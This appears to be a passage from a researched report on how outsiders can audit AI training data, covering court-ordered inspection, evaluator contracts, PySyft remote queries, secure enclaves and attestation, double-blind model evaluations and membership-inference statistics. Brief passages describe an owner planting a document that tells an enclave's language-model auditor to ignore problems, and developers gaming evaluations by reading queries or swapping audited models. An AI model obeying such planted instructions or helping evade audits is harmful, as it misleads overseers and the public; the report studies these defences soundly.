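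A trial might make more of the evidence public, but there may never be one. Both sides have asked Stein to decide the case without a trial, and he had not ruled by 2 November 2026 (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026). A settlement can also end a case before the evidence comes out in court. Anthropic agreed to pay book authors $1.5 billion over pirated works, the largest copyright settlement so far, according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026).

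### Access by agreement

Developers also give outsiders access voluntarily, usually to evaluate a model's abilities and risks. These reviewers work under a contract that can determine what they see and what they may publish.

In October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict control over what outside evaluators could make public. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises the report, which relied on two people who knew about the talks. The companies were worried about trade secrets, particularly that reviewers working inside one lab might later take what they learned to a rival. The ideas under discussion included having the lab's staff watch the reviewers and banning reviewers from working at two labs at once.

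Weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said reviewers should be able to publish their main findings without the company editing them. OpenAI had made a similar promise. The two sources said both companies still wanted strict control on 5 October, though one added that Anthropic's talks with some reviewers seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not describe all of the company's work with reviewers. It said its established evaluators choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but it reviews and approves reports by new firms until they are familiar with its models. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over entire reports. It usually removes confidential details, and it lets evaluators tell readers if the cuts were large.

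The worry about leaks is reasonable, because someone who works inside two competing labs could do real damage without meaning to. That risk justifies removing a technical detail from a report, but not changing the reviewer's conclusion. Anthropic's right to approve reports by new firms is harder to defend. A new firm has the least reputation to protect it in a disagreement with the company, and readers cannot tell whether an approved report was originally more critical. OpenAI's rule on large cuts is better for readers, although a small cut can also remove the most important fact.

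### What an inspector can miss

In both kinds of access, the developer decides what the inspector sees. The Times's protocol covers data used to train the "relevant" models, and OpenAI assembles that data. OpenAI must provide it as kept in the ordinary course of business, which makes it harder to substitute a tidied copy. The plaintiffs can request further datasets that have been disclosed or discovered, so they first have to learn that a dataset exists. The procedure does not independently verify that the files in the room are the ones used to train a particular model.

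Inspectors can overlook a dataset they have access to. In May 2026, the publishers asked OpenAI about the 78 million conversations from Project Giraffe, which they had been demanding for months. According to their motion, OpenAI answered that the dataset had been on the inspection machine since April 2025. The publishers suspect that OpenAI either hid the dataset there or did not know about it. In either case, the publishers' experts had access to it for a year without recognising it.

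Inspectors also have to know what to search for, because they can read only a tiny fraction of the data. Someone reading at 250 words a minute for 150 hours would get through about 3 million tokens, roughly one two-millionth of the data used to pretrain Olmo 3. The Times can compare the data with its archive of articles, but a data protection authority looking for medical records has no such archive. Word matching also misses paraphrases, so OpenAI's proposal for selecting conversations would probably have left out many answers in which ChatGPT summarised an article in different words, even though those answers could still have taken readers away from the Times.

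### The force of an order and of a contract

A court's greatest advantage over the voluntary measures is that it can punish a developer for incomplete evidence. If a company disobeys an order to hand over evidence, American judges can treat disputed facts as proved, stop the company from using its own evidence, and make it pay the other side's costs. If the company destroyed electronic records to keep them from its opponent, the judge can tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable. The company therefore risks a penalty for missing data even when nobody can reconstruct it. A company's chosen witness also speaks for the whole company, so if the witness answers that the company does not know something, it can be held to that answer.

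These powers work slowly and only after someone has discovered the problem. If the publishers are right about Project Giraffe, OpenAI's inaccurate statements went uncorrected for well over a year. By their count, it took at least fourteen motions and eleven hearings to reach the request for sanctions. Few authors could afford that on their own. Wang also noted that courts punish a company for poor testimony only when the failings are egregious.

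A contract gives a reviewer weaker remedies than a court order does. If Anthropic or OpenAI withheld a file, an evaluator could complain, leave or perhaps sue for breach, but usually no judge would oversee the inspection and the evaluator could not question employees under oath. The developer can also choose a different firm next time, which gives evaluators a reason to stay on good terms with it. The European AI Office has more power than a contractual reviewer because it can fine a company for misleading replies.

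One advantage of a contract is that the reviewer can start before a model's release, whereas the Times sued a year after ChatGPT was released. The reviewer also does not need to have been harmed, and can investigate problems for which no plaintiff exists. If the contract allows it, the reviewer can publish a conclusion within weeks, while the Times's findings are still largely sealed after almost three years. A developer that wants outsiders to believe the review could agree in advance to let the reviewer say what was withheld and whether that changed the conclusion.

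## Remote queries and secure enclaves

The experts in OpenAI's inspection room could read the training data, so the court's protocol had to control what they took out of it. Remote queries and secure enclaves avoid that problem by letting an outsider run computations on data she never sees. In a remote query, she writes a program, the developer runs it on its own computers, and she receives only the result. A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that hides code and data even from whoever operates the machine. Either design lets an author looking for one book search every document in a corpus, not just a released sample.

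### Structured transparency

Both designs fit a framework called structured transparency, which *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) introduced. The framework starts from the observation that sharing information usually gives away too much or proves too little. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues give several reasons for this in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*. Once someone has a copy of a file, no technical barrier stops her from passing it on. Useful facts also come bundled with others. For example, a driving licence that proves a customer's age also shows her address. And a recipient cannot tell whether the holder edited a file before sending it. A trusted auditor can solve all of these problems, but someone then has to oversee the auditor.

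The framework breaks the task into five requirements, which Bluemke and colleagues illustrate using the example of a letter. The last column applies them to a training corpus.

| Requirement | In a letter | In a query about a training corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | The envelope | The outsider computes on the documents without reading them |
| Output privacy | Leaving sensitive details out | She cannot reconstruct the documents from the result |
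| Input verification | The signature | She can check that the data is what the developer promised |
| Output verification | The wax seal | She can check that her program produced the result |
| Flow governance | A safe with a combination lock | Nobody can change the agreed use of the data alone |

A basic remote query keeps the corpus private and limits what the result reveals. An enclave also lets the outsider check that her program produced the result. Neither design shows that the developer supplied the right corpus.

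### A remote query with PySyft

PySyft is free software from the nonprofit OpenMined for running queries on other people's data. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes the procedure:

1. The developer provides mock data, invented documents in the same format as the real ones.
2. The evaluator studies the mock data and writes her query as a program in Python.
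3. She tests the program on the mock data to make sure that it runs and returns what she expects.
4. She submits the program to the developer, which approves it or asks for changes.
5. The developer runs the approved program on the real data.
6. The developer sends her the results.

Mock data gives the researcher something to debug her program on, but it shows her only the format of the real data. If half the real documents are badly scanned books full of misspelt words, she may not find out until her search has missed them.

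The developer's review protects the people and companies whose text is in the corpus, because a program described as counting documents about influenza could also copy them into its output. But the developer also learns exactly what the evaluator is looking for and can refuse the request. In the deployments examined in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025), the owner could refuse any question. Beers and Toner want legislation to require cooperation with important research. Their example is a proposed American law that would require social media companies to give internal data to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted.

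Companies have answered remote queries about real internal data. In 2023 the French video platform Dailymotion took part in a pilot for the Christchurch Call, a coalition against extremist content online. Dailymotion uploaded a dataset that linked each video's title and tags to how strongly its algorithm recommended the video. Outside researchers queried the dataset and found that the algorithm did not disproportionately amplify the most suggestive videos. According to Beers and Toner, the parties could skip an extensive legal review because the researchers never saw the data. The pilot is good evidence that a company will accept this arrangement for a question it has approved, but it did not involve a language model's training data.

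### The EleutherAI demonstration

OpenMined and the research group EleutherAI tried the procedure on a private dataset of text for training language models. The evaluator searched it for three biological agents that laboratories use routinely: the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the influenza virus and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). These stood in for the more dangerous pathogens that a real safety review would look for.

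The dataset, which did not come from a commercial model, combined part of a public web collection, a public set of instruction examples, and non-public documents from the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) with a lot of information about the three agents. It held just over 200,000 documents, while Olmo 3's pretraining mix has about 19,000 times as many. Because the dataset was small and purpose-built, the team knew which documents were relevant and could measure how well the search worked.

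The evaluator used a standard method called TF-IDF, which favours documents that use a search term often and terms that few documents contain. In its usual form,

score = (occurrences of the term in the document) × ln(*N* / *n*),

where *N* is the number of documents and *n* is the number that contain the term. In a collection of 200,000, a term that appears in 20 documents gets a weight of 9.2, and a term that appears in half of them gets 0.7.

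For a search, precision is the share of returned documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the search returns.

| Search term | Recall | Precision | Share of the dataset returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| "influenza" | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.03% |
| "RSV" | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.03% |
| "subtilis" | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.01% |

The search for "subtilis" probably did best because writers have few other ways to refer to the bacterium. The figures imply that the search for "influenza" returned about 60 documents, about 13 of them relevant, and missed about ten other relevant ones.

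EleutherAI inspected the results before releasing them and gave the evaluator only a summary, without the documents. EleutherAI and OpenMined both report roughly 60 flagged documents, but the percentages imply more than 100 across the three searches, so the lists may have overlapped. Withholding the documents would make sense if they described a dangerous pathogen, but it leaves the evaluator relying on the owner's judgement, especially when precision is low. About eight of every nine documents that the RSV search returned were irrelevant. An evaluator who knows only that the search returned 60 documents cannot tell whether any of them matter. OpenMined suggests that a developer could release a small subsample to the evaluator, which would help.

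### When a search finds nothing

OpenMined describes the purpose of the search as a yes-or-no answer: does the dataset contain the agents or not? One genuine match is enough for a yes. A no requires much more, because a recall of 0.57 means that the search missed 43 percent of the relevant documents. If it misses each one independently with that probability, and the dataset contains *K* of them, then

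P(the search finds none) = 0.43^*K*.

| Relevant documents in the dataset | Chance that the search finds none |
|---|---|
| 1 | 43% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 5 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 0.02% |

An empty result would therefore nearly rule out ten relevant documents but would be weak evidence against a single one. If the evaluator had thought it equally likely that the dataset contained exactly one such document or none, an empty result should lower her estimate of the chance that it contains one only from 50 to 30 percent. Even a few documents can matter because, OpenMined warns, large models can learn effectively from a handful of loosely related ones.

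The formula is also too optimistic, because the misses were not independent. Many of the missing documents were about products and reagents, so the search seems to have been worse at finding that kind of page. It might return nothing from a dataset with a hundred such pages and no other text on influenza. On a real corpus, the evaluator would not know the recall, since nobody would have a list of the relevant documents. OpenMined advises measuring a search's performance before running it remotely. The evaluator could also ask the developer to mix some of her own documents into a copy of the corpus, then see how many the search finds.

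Even with a better search, the problem remains that the developer runs it. A developer that wanted a clean result could delete documents beforehand, change the count afterwards, or run the program on other data, and the evaluator would receive the same kind of answer in every case. OpenMined acknowledges that evaluators still need a way to verify that their query ran unaltered and on the promised data.

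### How a secure enclave works

Enclaves were designed for customers who rent computers from a cloud company they do not fully trust. As *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains, the processor isolates the enclave from the rest of the machine, so the cloud company's software cannot read its memory. The software inside also has to close the usual ways in and out by disabling the keyboard, the screen and remote login, and by restricting outgoing messages.

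Encryption keeps the data unreadable to an engineer who removes the memory chips or copies the disk. Each time an enclave starts, the processor creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The key stays inside dedicated hardware and disappears when the enclave stops. Software in the enclave separately encrypts anything it writes to disk.

The evaluator still needs to know that she is dealing with a real enclave, and that it is running the software she agreed to. Attestation provides this assurance:

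1. The manufacturer puts a unique secret into each chip. The chip derives a signing key from it, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the enclave starts, each layer of software takes a hash of the next one before running it, from the firmware up to the application.
3. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys for receiving messages.
4. The evaluator sends a random number. The chip signs a report that contains this number, the hashes and the public half of the temporary keys. The random number stops anyone from passing off an old report as new.
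5. She checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with the ones she expects.
6. If everything matches, she encrypts her data so that only this enclave can read it, and sends it.

A hash is useful in step 5 only if she knows which software produces it. Ideally the software is open source and builds identically every time, so that anyone can compile it and get the same hash. The lowest layers of firmware are closed, so users have to trust Intel or AMD for those. The scheme also assumes that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer do not conspire against the customer. An attestation is only as trustworthy as the chip that signs it, and *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have published attacks on enclave hardware.

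Two parties who distrust each other can share an enclave. Trask and colleagues illustrate this with a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their fortunes. The millionaires agree on a short program that compares two numbers, reports which is larger and deletes both. Each checks the attestation, sends in a bank balance and receives only the answer.

This works because both millionaires can read the program. In an AI evaluation, the program may be a trade secret, particularly the code that runs the developer's model. Trask and colleagues propose letting each party hide parts of its code if those parts use only functions from an approved list. These functions can, for example, add or multiply numbers, but none can send data out of the enclave. The other party learns what the hidden code is able to do without learning how it works.

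### The Anthropic and Gemini pilots

In 2024, OpenMined, staff from the UK AISI and Anthropic tested whether two organisations could jointly run an evaluation in an enclave. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old open model from OpenAI, as a stand-in for its own models. AISI supplied five rows from a public biology dataset in place of secret test questions. Both sides had to approve the code before the enclave would run it.

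The pilot's design hid the model's weights from the institute and the questions from Anthropic. But Anthropic could see the institute's evaluation code, according to Beers and Toner, and the researcher who ran the test could see the model's architecture. This did no harm with GPT-2, whose architecture is public, but a company would not want to reveal the architecture of its latest model. OpenMined later acknowledged in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the pilot had not achieved the main goal of protecting two organisations' confidential assets.

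Google DeepMind then took part in a test with real secrets, announced on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The test used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a commercial model whose weights Google keeps private. One evaluator, AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI, used prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. The prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons, and no model had ever processed them. The other evaluator, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, used its own private prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

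Neither evaluator could see Gemini's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the model's responses. In AVERI's evaluation, its own staff decrypted and judged the responses. The table compares this arrangement with those in the earlier projects.

| Project | What the evaluator could not see | What the owner could not see | Were the assets secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dailymotion, 2023 | Recommendation data | Nothing relevant | Yes |
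| EleutherAI demonstration | Documents | Nothing relevant | Some of the documents |
| Anthropic and UK AISI, 2024 | Model weights | Test questions | No, both were public stand-ins |
| Google DeepMind with AVERI and Singapore's institute, 2026 | Gemini's weights and some of its code | Prompts and responses | Yes |

Trask and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the Gemini test. The model relied on Google's own software functions, and rewriting it to use only open ones would have taken too much work. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code or check it against an approved list, but it agreed to go ahead. The enclave's operating system is open source, but outsiders cannot build an identical copy because the build process uses private signing keys.

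The most important weakness is that Google played several roles. The evaluators wanted to keep their prompts from Google, yet the enclave ran on Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation. Nothing suggests that Google looked at the prompts, and doing so would have been much harder than reading the logs of an ordinary online service. But the evaluators still had to trust Google to some extent, so the technical report's phrase "cryptographic guarantees" is too strong for this test. Running the enclave on another company's cloud and using a separate service to check the attestation would remove much of this weakness.

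### What attestation proves about a corpus

The Anthropic and Gemini pilots evaluated models, and the evaluators' questions were the only datasets involved. To audit training data, the developer would load its corpus into the enclave and the auditor would load her search program. Schnabl and colleagues describe an attestation that would suit this purpose. The enclave takes hashes of everything that goes in and of the result that comes out, and signs them together. For a corpus *C*, a program *P* and a result *R*, the signed statement would amount to:

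program *P* ran on files *C* and produced result *R*.

Running the query in a secure enclave would prevent two of the ways a developer could cheat: secretly altering the auditor's program and changing the count afterwards. If the query reported 4,000 matching documents, the auditor could be confident that the count was correct for the files in the enclave.

The statement does not prove that *C* is the full corpus, or that *C* trained the model. Suppose a developer deletes an archive of pirated books and loads everything else into the enclave. The search finds no pirated books, and the enclave issues a genuine certificate for that result. An author who saw the certificate might reasonably think somebody had checked whether the model was trained on her book, but the check covered only the files the developer chose to supply.

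Bluemke and colleagues treat this as a problem of input verification, separate from privacy. In some cases cryptography handles it well. A bar customer with a suitable digital driving licence could prove that she is over 18 without showing her address, and the bar would believe her because the government vouches for the licence. A training corpus has no such outside authority behind it, and if the developer signs its own files, the signature shows only who supplied them.

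The hash of *C* is still useful because it ties the developer to one set of files. Two auditors can confirm that they searched the same corpus. If the developer published a hash commitment when it trained the model, the auditors can also confirm that the files have not changed since. If an employee later reveals a missing dataset, the developer can't claim it was in the enclave all along. Connecting the files to a particular model also requires a proof of training.

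It is easier to verify that a company is using the model it had audited than to verify that it trained the model on the data it had audited. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, a company serves its model to customers from an enclave, which checks that the model's hash matches the one in the audit before answering any questions. The company therefore can't pass an audit with a cautious model and sell access to a different one. (In 2025, Beers and Toner listed this kind of swap among the tricks that OpenMined's tools might prevent in future.) The check works because the model has to be running when a customer uses it, but it can't be applied to the corpus in the same way because training ended months earlier.

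### An AI auditor inside the enclave

Keyword searches cannot answer some of the most important questions about a corpus, such as whether it contains private medical records, but an AI system that understood the documents might. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a language model auditor that runs inside an enclave, reads a data owner's files, and answers an outsider's questions with only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".

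The short answers limit how much the outsider can extract. With four possible answers, each one carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Rowstron suggests a limit of about 40 questions per session, so the answers could reveal at most 40 × 2 = 80 bits, equivalent to ten characters of plain text. Without a limit, an outsider could reconstruct a secret by asking about it one bit at a time. The time the auditor takes to answer might also leak information, and Rowstron suggests making every answer take equally long if that is a concern.

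Rowstron tested the system on the published code behind 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private. The outsider's software queried each codebase to check for five properties described in the paper. When Rowstron paired papers with the wrong code, the system could distinguish these pairs from the correct ones. This is encouraging for small collections of files, but a training corpus would be much harder to check.

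The owner lists and hashes its own files before the audit begins. The auditor can detect a file that has changed since then, but not one that the owner left off the list. The owner also runs the search tool that the auditor uses to find relevant files. In Rowstron's example settings, the auditor can make 50 requests for each question, or 2,000 in a session of 40 questions. Within those limits, the auditor could read only a tiny fraction of a corpus with billions of documents, so the answers would depend heavily on what the search tool returned.

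An owner could also manipulate the auditor by planting a document that tells the language model to ignore any problems. Rowstron does not think the system can prevent this without making the audit worse. Instead, the enclave and the owner both sign a running record of everything the auditor read, so the planted document would leave evidence. But the detailed record is encrypted for the owner, so the outsider would need the owner's cooperation, or perhaps a court order, to read it. Even if the developer is honest, pages from the open web may contain instructions that manipulate the auditor.

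A small language model can run entirely inside the enclave but may reason poorly. For harder questions, the auditor can send material to a more capable model, such as GPT or Gemini, through its maker's online service. Few AI companies would agree to that, because it would show parts of their training data to a competitor. Rowstron expects that enclaves on graphics processors (GPUs) will eventually solve this problem by allowing a frontier model to run inside the enclave.

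No one appears to have published an enclave review of a frontier model's training corpus. The EleutherAI demonstration searched a small, specially assembled dataset and did not use an enclave. The Gemini evaluations protected a commercial model but did not examine its training data.

### Why evaluators need privacy too

Most proposals for outside access aim to protect the developer. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that evaluators need protection as well. They state the problem using sets. Let *P*_M be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private and *R*_E the information that the evaluator requires from it. Let *P*_E be what the evaluator wants to keep private and *R*_M what the owner requires from her. There is a mutual privacy problem when both overlaps contain something:

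*P*_M ∩ *R*_E ≠ ∅ and *P*_E ∩ *R*_M ≠ ∅.

In an audit of training data, the evaluator wants to examine the corpus, but the developer wants to keep it secret. The evaluator may also want to keep the query secret, while the developer wants to read it to make sure it won't leak documents.

Evaluators usually want secrecy to keep their test questions out of future training data. Some developers promise not to retain the questions they receive, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that evaluators can verify this. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions, not on their fully private set.

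A developer that knows the method of an evaluation can also prepare for it. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Some Volkswagen cars contained software that recognised the official test from signs such as steering wheel position and speed, and changed how the emission controls worked. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, since it usually knows when a test is taking place. To cheat on a query of its training data, the developer could simply read the query, delete the documents it would find, and then approve it.

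One objection to secret evaluations is that they are hard to scrutinise. If an evaluator ran a search as weak as the one for influenza and announced that a corpus was clean, outsiders would need to see the query to know how little that meant. To address this, Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an independent body could accredit evaluators, and that only the most sensitive evaluations, such as those involving national security, need to stay fully private. For a corpus, the evaluator could also publish her query after the search, once the hash has fixed which files she searched, but she would then need a new query for the next audit.

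Another objection is that developers can help improve an evaluation if they know what it involves. After the group now called METR tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have helped the group find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about the methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer can provide most of this help by giving evaluators more access and information in advance. That seems right for training data, because a developer can explain the data's file formats, duplicates and filters without knowing which documents the evaluator wants to find.

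Enclaves could give both sides privacy, but hiding the query would prevent the developer from reviewing it, and that review is the developer's best protection against a program that copies out text. A limit on the output, like Rowstron's 80 bits, would have to replace the review. Bucknall and colleagues also consider a trusted intermediary who sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but both sides would have to agree on the intermediary, and the developer would have to give up some control. Under voluntary agreements, a developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can decline to take part.

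### Cost and scale

The 2024 pilot suggests that agreement takes longer than computation. Even with everyone on the same call, it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to create, approve and run a five-question evaluation. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took only 71 seconds. Two years later, the report on the Gemini tests still names legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. Participants in the 2024 call wanted something as simple as the padlock icon browsers show for secure connections.

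The computing overhead of an enclave depends on the hardware. Trask and colleagues cite an overhead of less than 5 percent for enclaves on Nvidia's H100 GPUs. The overhead was far higher for Schnabl and colleagues, who ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B in Amazon enclaves that use only CPUs.

| Setup | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, in an enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 |
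| Ordinary processor, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| GPU, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 |

The paper's introduction puts the cost of the enclave at 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but these prices imply about 48 times. The 21.7 figure matches the cost of an ordinary processor without an enclave. Doing without a GPU therefore multiplies the cost by about 22, and the enclave roughly doubles it again.

Large models are still difficult to fit in a secure enclave. The Gemini evaluations used a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, but the biggest models need many GPUs working together. Trask and colleagues name clusters of enclaves as the next step. The 2024 pilot report warns that the timing of messages between GPUs in such a cluster could leak information about the model.

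A keyword search of a corpus avoids most of these limits, because a program can read the documents one after another and does not need a GPU. A machine reading one gigabyte per second could search FineWeb, which is about 44 terabytes, in about 12 hours. By contrast, having an AI auditor read all 5.9 trillion tokens behind Olmo 3 would cost about $7 million at $0.12 per 100,000 tokens, or about $340 million at the enclave price of $5.80. Those prices are from a test in which the model also wrote answers, so reading alone should cost less. An auditor with a normal budget would do better to run keyword searches on the whole corpus and have the AI read a random sample.

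## Testing a disclosure against the model itself

Even in a secure enclave, an outsider can search only the files that the developer supplies. But she can look for independent evidence in the model, because training on a text makes a model slightly better at predicting it. An author might find evidence that a developer used her book despite denying it, either by measuring how well the model predicts the book or by trying to make the model repeat it. Shen and colleagues point out that querying a model can't reveal whether people consented to the use of their data.

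### How membership inference works

Membership inference relies on the first method. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. For a document *d* of *n* tokens, the simplest score is the average log-probability of the tokens that actually come next:

*L*(*d*) = (1/*n*) × [log *p*(*w*₁) + log *p*(*w*₂ | *w*₁) + … + log *p*(*w*ₙ | *w*₁ … *w*ₙ₋₁)].

A high score means that the model predicted the text well. It may have trained on the text, but a standard contract would also score highly because all contracts sound alike. Stronger tests therefore subtract the score from a reference model, ideally one with the same training except for the document in question:

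score = *L*(*d*) under the target model − *L*(*d*) under the reference model.

To set a cutoff, the tester then scores documents that she knows the developer did not use, and picks a value that only a small share of them, perhaps 1 percent, exceed. This share is the false-positive rate. The true-positive rate is the share of used documents that exceed the same cutoff. Researchers also report the AUC, the chance that a random used document scores higher than a random unused one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

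Anyone can compute these scores for a model with downloadable weights. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that users of commercial models typically can't see the token probabilities. The test is therefore hardest to run on the models whose developers disclose least.

### Early results and the problem of dates

Early tests on language models reported AUCs of about 0.8. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers had sorted the documents by date. They counted text from before a model's training cutoff as used in training and text from afterwards as unused. One popular benchmark compared Wikipedia pages from before 2017 with pages from after 2023. A page about a referendum in February 2023 is obviously new, so a program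 could sort many of the pages correctly without consulting the model. Later researchers built simple classifiers that did this and outperformed the best published tests.

Newer studies match the two groups more carefully. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) matched used and unused documents on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. A classifier that saw only the documents' words did no better than chance at telling the two groups apart. The researchers then tried 18 membership tests on OLMo 2 models of four sizes, and the best average AUC was 0.68. Two methods reached that score. One of them, among the oldest and simplest tested, adjusts the model's score for how well an ordinary file-compression program shrinks the text.

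The averages combine very different results for different types of data. The more effective methods had an AUC of 0.86 for purpose-built mathematics datasets and 0.59 for everything else. A developer's denial that it trained on a well-known set of maths problems is therefore easier to check than a denial that it trained on a news site.

Hayes and colleagues tested whether better reference models would solve the problem. They trained more than 4,000 small models and compared each target with 128 references, which would be prohibitively expensive for a commercial model. The AUC still stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions. In one experiment, it rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when a model was trained on half as much data for two passes instead of one. Developers repeat the data they value most, so those texts may be the easiest to detect.

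### A controlled experiment on OLMo 2

The most informative experiment so far controlled the training data. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the 50-billion-token midtraining of OLMo 2 1B. They assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, matched by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one from each pair to insert into the training data. The Allen Institute's original model had trained on the same data in the same order, without the insertions, so it was a nearly perfect reference.

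For 4,832 of the pairs, the inserted document was new to the model and appeared only once. It gained more than its partner in 85.4 percent of these pairs, so a single exposure clearly has an effect. The effect was small, raising the probability of each correct token by about 2 percent on average, and it varied widely between documents. The AUC was 0.767, but at a false-positive rate of 1 percent the test caught only 3.8 percent of the inserted documents. Allowing for the noise in each document's score raised this to 8.8 percent.

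Short, formulaic texts were easier to detect. With a separate cutoff for each type of document, the basic test detected 52 percent of posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, but only 5.5 percent of scientific papers. Detection also improved with repetition, from 41 percent of papers that the model saw four times to 79 percent of those it saw eight times, though these figures come from only about 100 pairs each. After post-training, 89 percent of the average effect remained.

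The experiment covered one small model and one late stage of training. It also used a better reference model than a real outsider could obtain, so an outsider would probably do worse than 3.8 percent on a long document that appeared once in a commercial model's corpus.

### What a 1 percent false-positive rate means

How much a 1 percent false-positive rate matters depends on how many of the tested documents the developer used. Suppose a publisher tests 10,000 articles with a method that has the detection rates above.

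| Articles really used | False accusations | Correct, if used once | Share of accusations that are correct | Correct, if used eight times | Share of accusations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 1 | 0.8% | 16 | 14% |
| 500 | 95 | 19 | 17% | 395 | 81% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 190 | 79% | 3,950 | 99% |

If the developer used only 20 articles, the publisher would get about 100 false accusations and one correct one. Even if the model had seen each of those articles eight times, six out of seven accusations would be wrong. The test is much more convincing if the publisher already has good reason to think the developer copied much of its archive.

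A negative result is even weaker evidence. If an author thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a developer trained on her book a single time, and the test doesn't flag the book, she should lower her estimate only to about 49 percent. A developer therefore can't use such a result to support its denial that it trained on the book.

### From passages to collections

Averaging over many documents cancels much of the variation. Banaei and colleagues calculate that 13 matched pairs would be enough to detect, 80 percent of the time, that the developer had used a group of documents. With a weaker reference model, the public version of OLMo 2 from before midtraining, the number rises to 87 pairs. A newspaper with thousands of articles can therefore learn much more than an author with one book, although it can't determine from the result which articles the developer used.

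Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, published in November, describe a method that covers all three questions: whether a developer used one document, whether it used a collection, and which documents in the collection it used. It works as follows:

1. The auditor splits each document into passages and computes several scores for each one. A formula fitted to documents whose status she already knows combines these into a single score.
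2. She compares each passage with passages from unused documents. Its *p*-value is roughly the share of those that score at least as high.
3. She averages cot(π*p*) over the passages to get a document score. A passage with *p* = 0.01 adds about 32 to the sum, while one with *p* = 0.5 adds nothing, so a few striking passages can stand out in a long book.
4. She ranks the document's score against those of a separate set of unused documents, which gives a *p*-value for the whole document.
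5. For the collection, she compares the full spread of document scores with the spread for unused documents. She then shuffles the two groups many times to see how often chance alone produces such a large difference.
6. To list the suspicious documents, she applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard way to limit the expected share of false accusations on a list.

In the last step, the auditor sorts the *p*-values of all *m* documents from lowest to highest. For a limit *q*, she finds the largest rank *r* at which the *p*-value is no more than *rq*/*m*, and lists the first *r* documents. With 100 documents and a limit of 10 percent, a list of one document would need a *p*-value of 0.001 or less. The lowest possible *p*-value is 1 divided by one more than the number of comparison documents, so she would need at least 999 comparison documents to produce a list of one.

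Three of the four case studies tested every part of the method. The table gives the results for collections of 30 to 100 documents, half of which the model had trained on.

| Data | Model and training | Single documents caught at 1% false positives | Collections detected | Used documents listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | Pythia-6.9B, pretraining | 15.6% | 75–100% | Under 10% |
| Synthetic educational text | Pythia-2.8B, ten passes of fine-tuning | 15.2% | 97–100% | Under a third |
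| Medical questions and answers | Llama 3.2 3B, two passes of fine-tuning | 53.5% | 100% | About 75% |

In these tests, false accusations stayed below the 10 percent limit on average. The test on scientific papers is closest to an author's or publisher's situation. There, the method usually detected the collection but could identify fewer than one in ten of the papers involved. Niu and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning data was easier to detect because the models were trained on it repeatedly. The fourth study, of books, tested only individual documents.

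### Unsuitable comparison data

The error limits hold only if the unused comparison documents are interchangeable with the unused documents under suspicion. Niu and colleagues prove that if the two groups differ, the limit on each error rate rises by up to δ, which measures how much the actual scores differ from those that interchangeable documents would produce. With δ = 0.2, a test with a 5 percent error limit could be wrong up to 25 percent of the time. An auditor of a secret corpus usually cannot measure δ.

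This happened in one of their own checks when they filled the medical comparison set with mostly long answers: false accusations exceeded the 10 percent limit for collections in which the model had trained on a tenth of the records. The study of books has a more basic weakness because it treats 105 books from 2021 or earlier as probably used and 60 books from 2023 as unused. Its results, like those of the early benchmarks, could therefore partly reflect publication dates.

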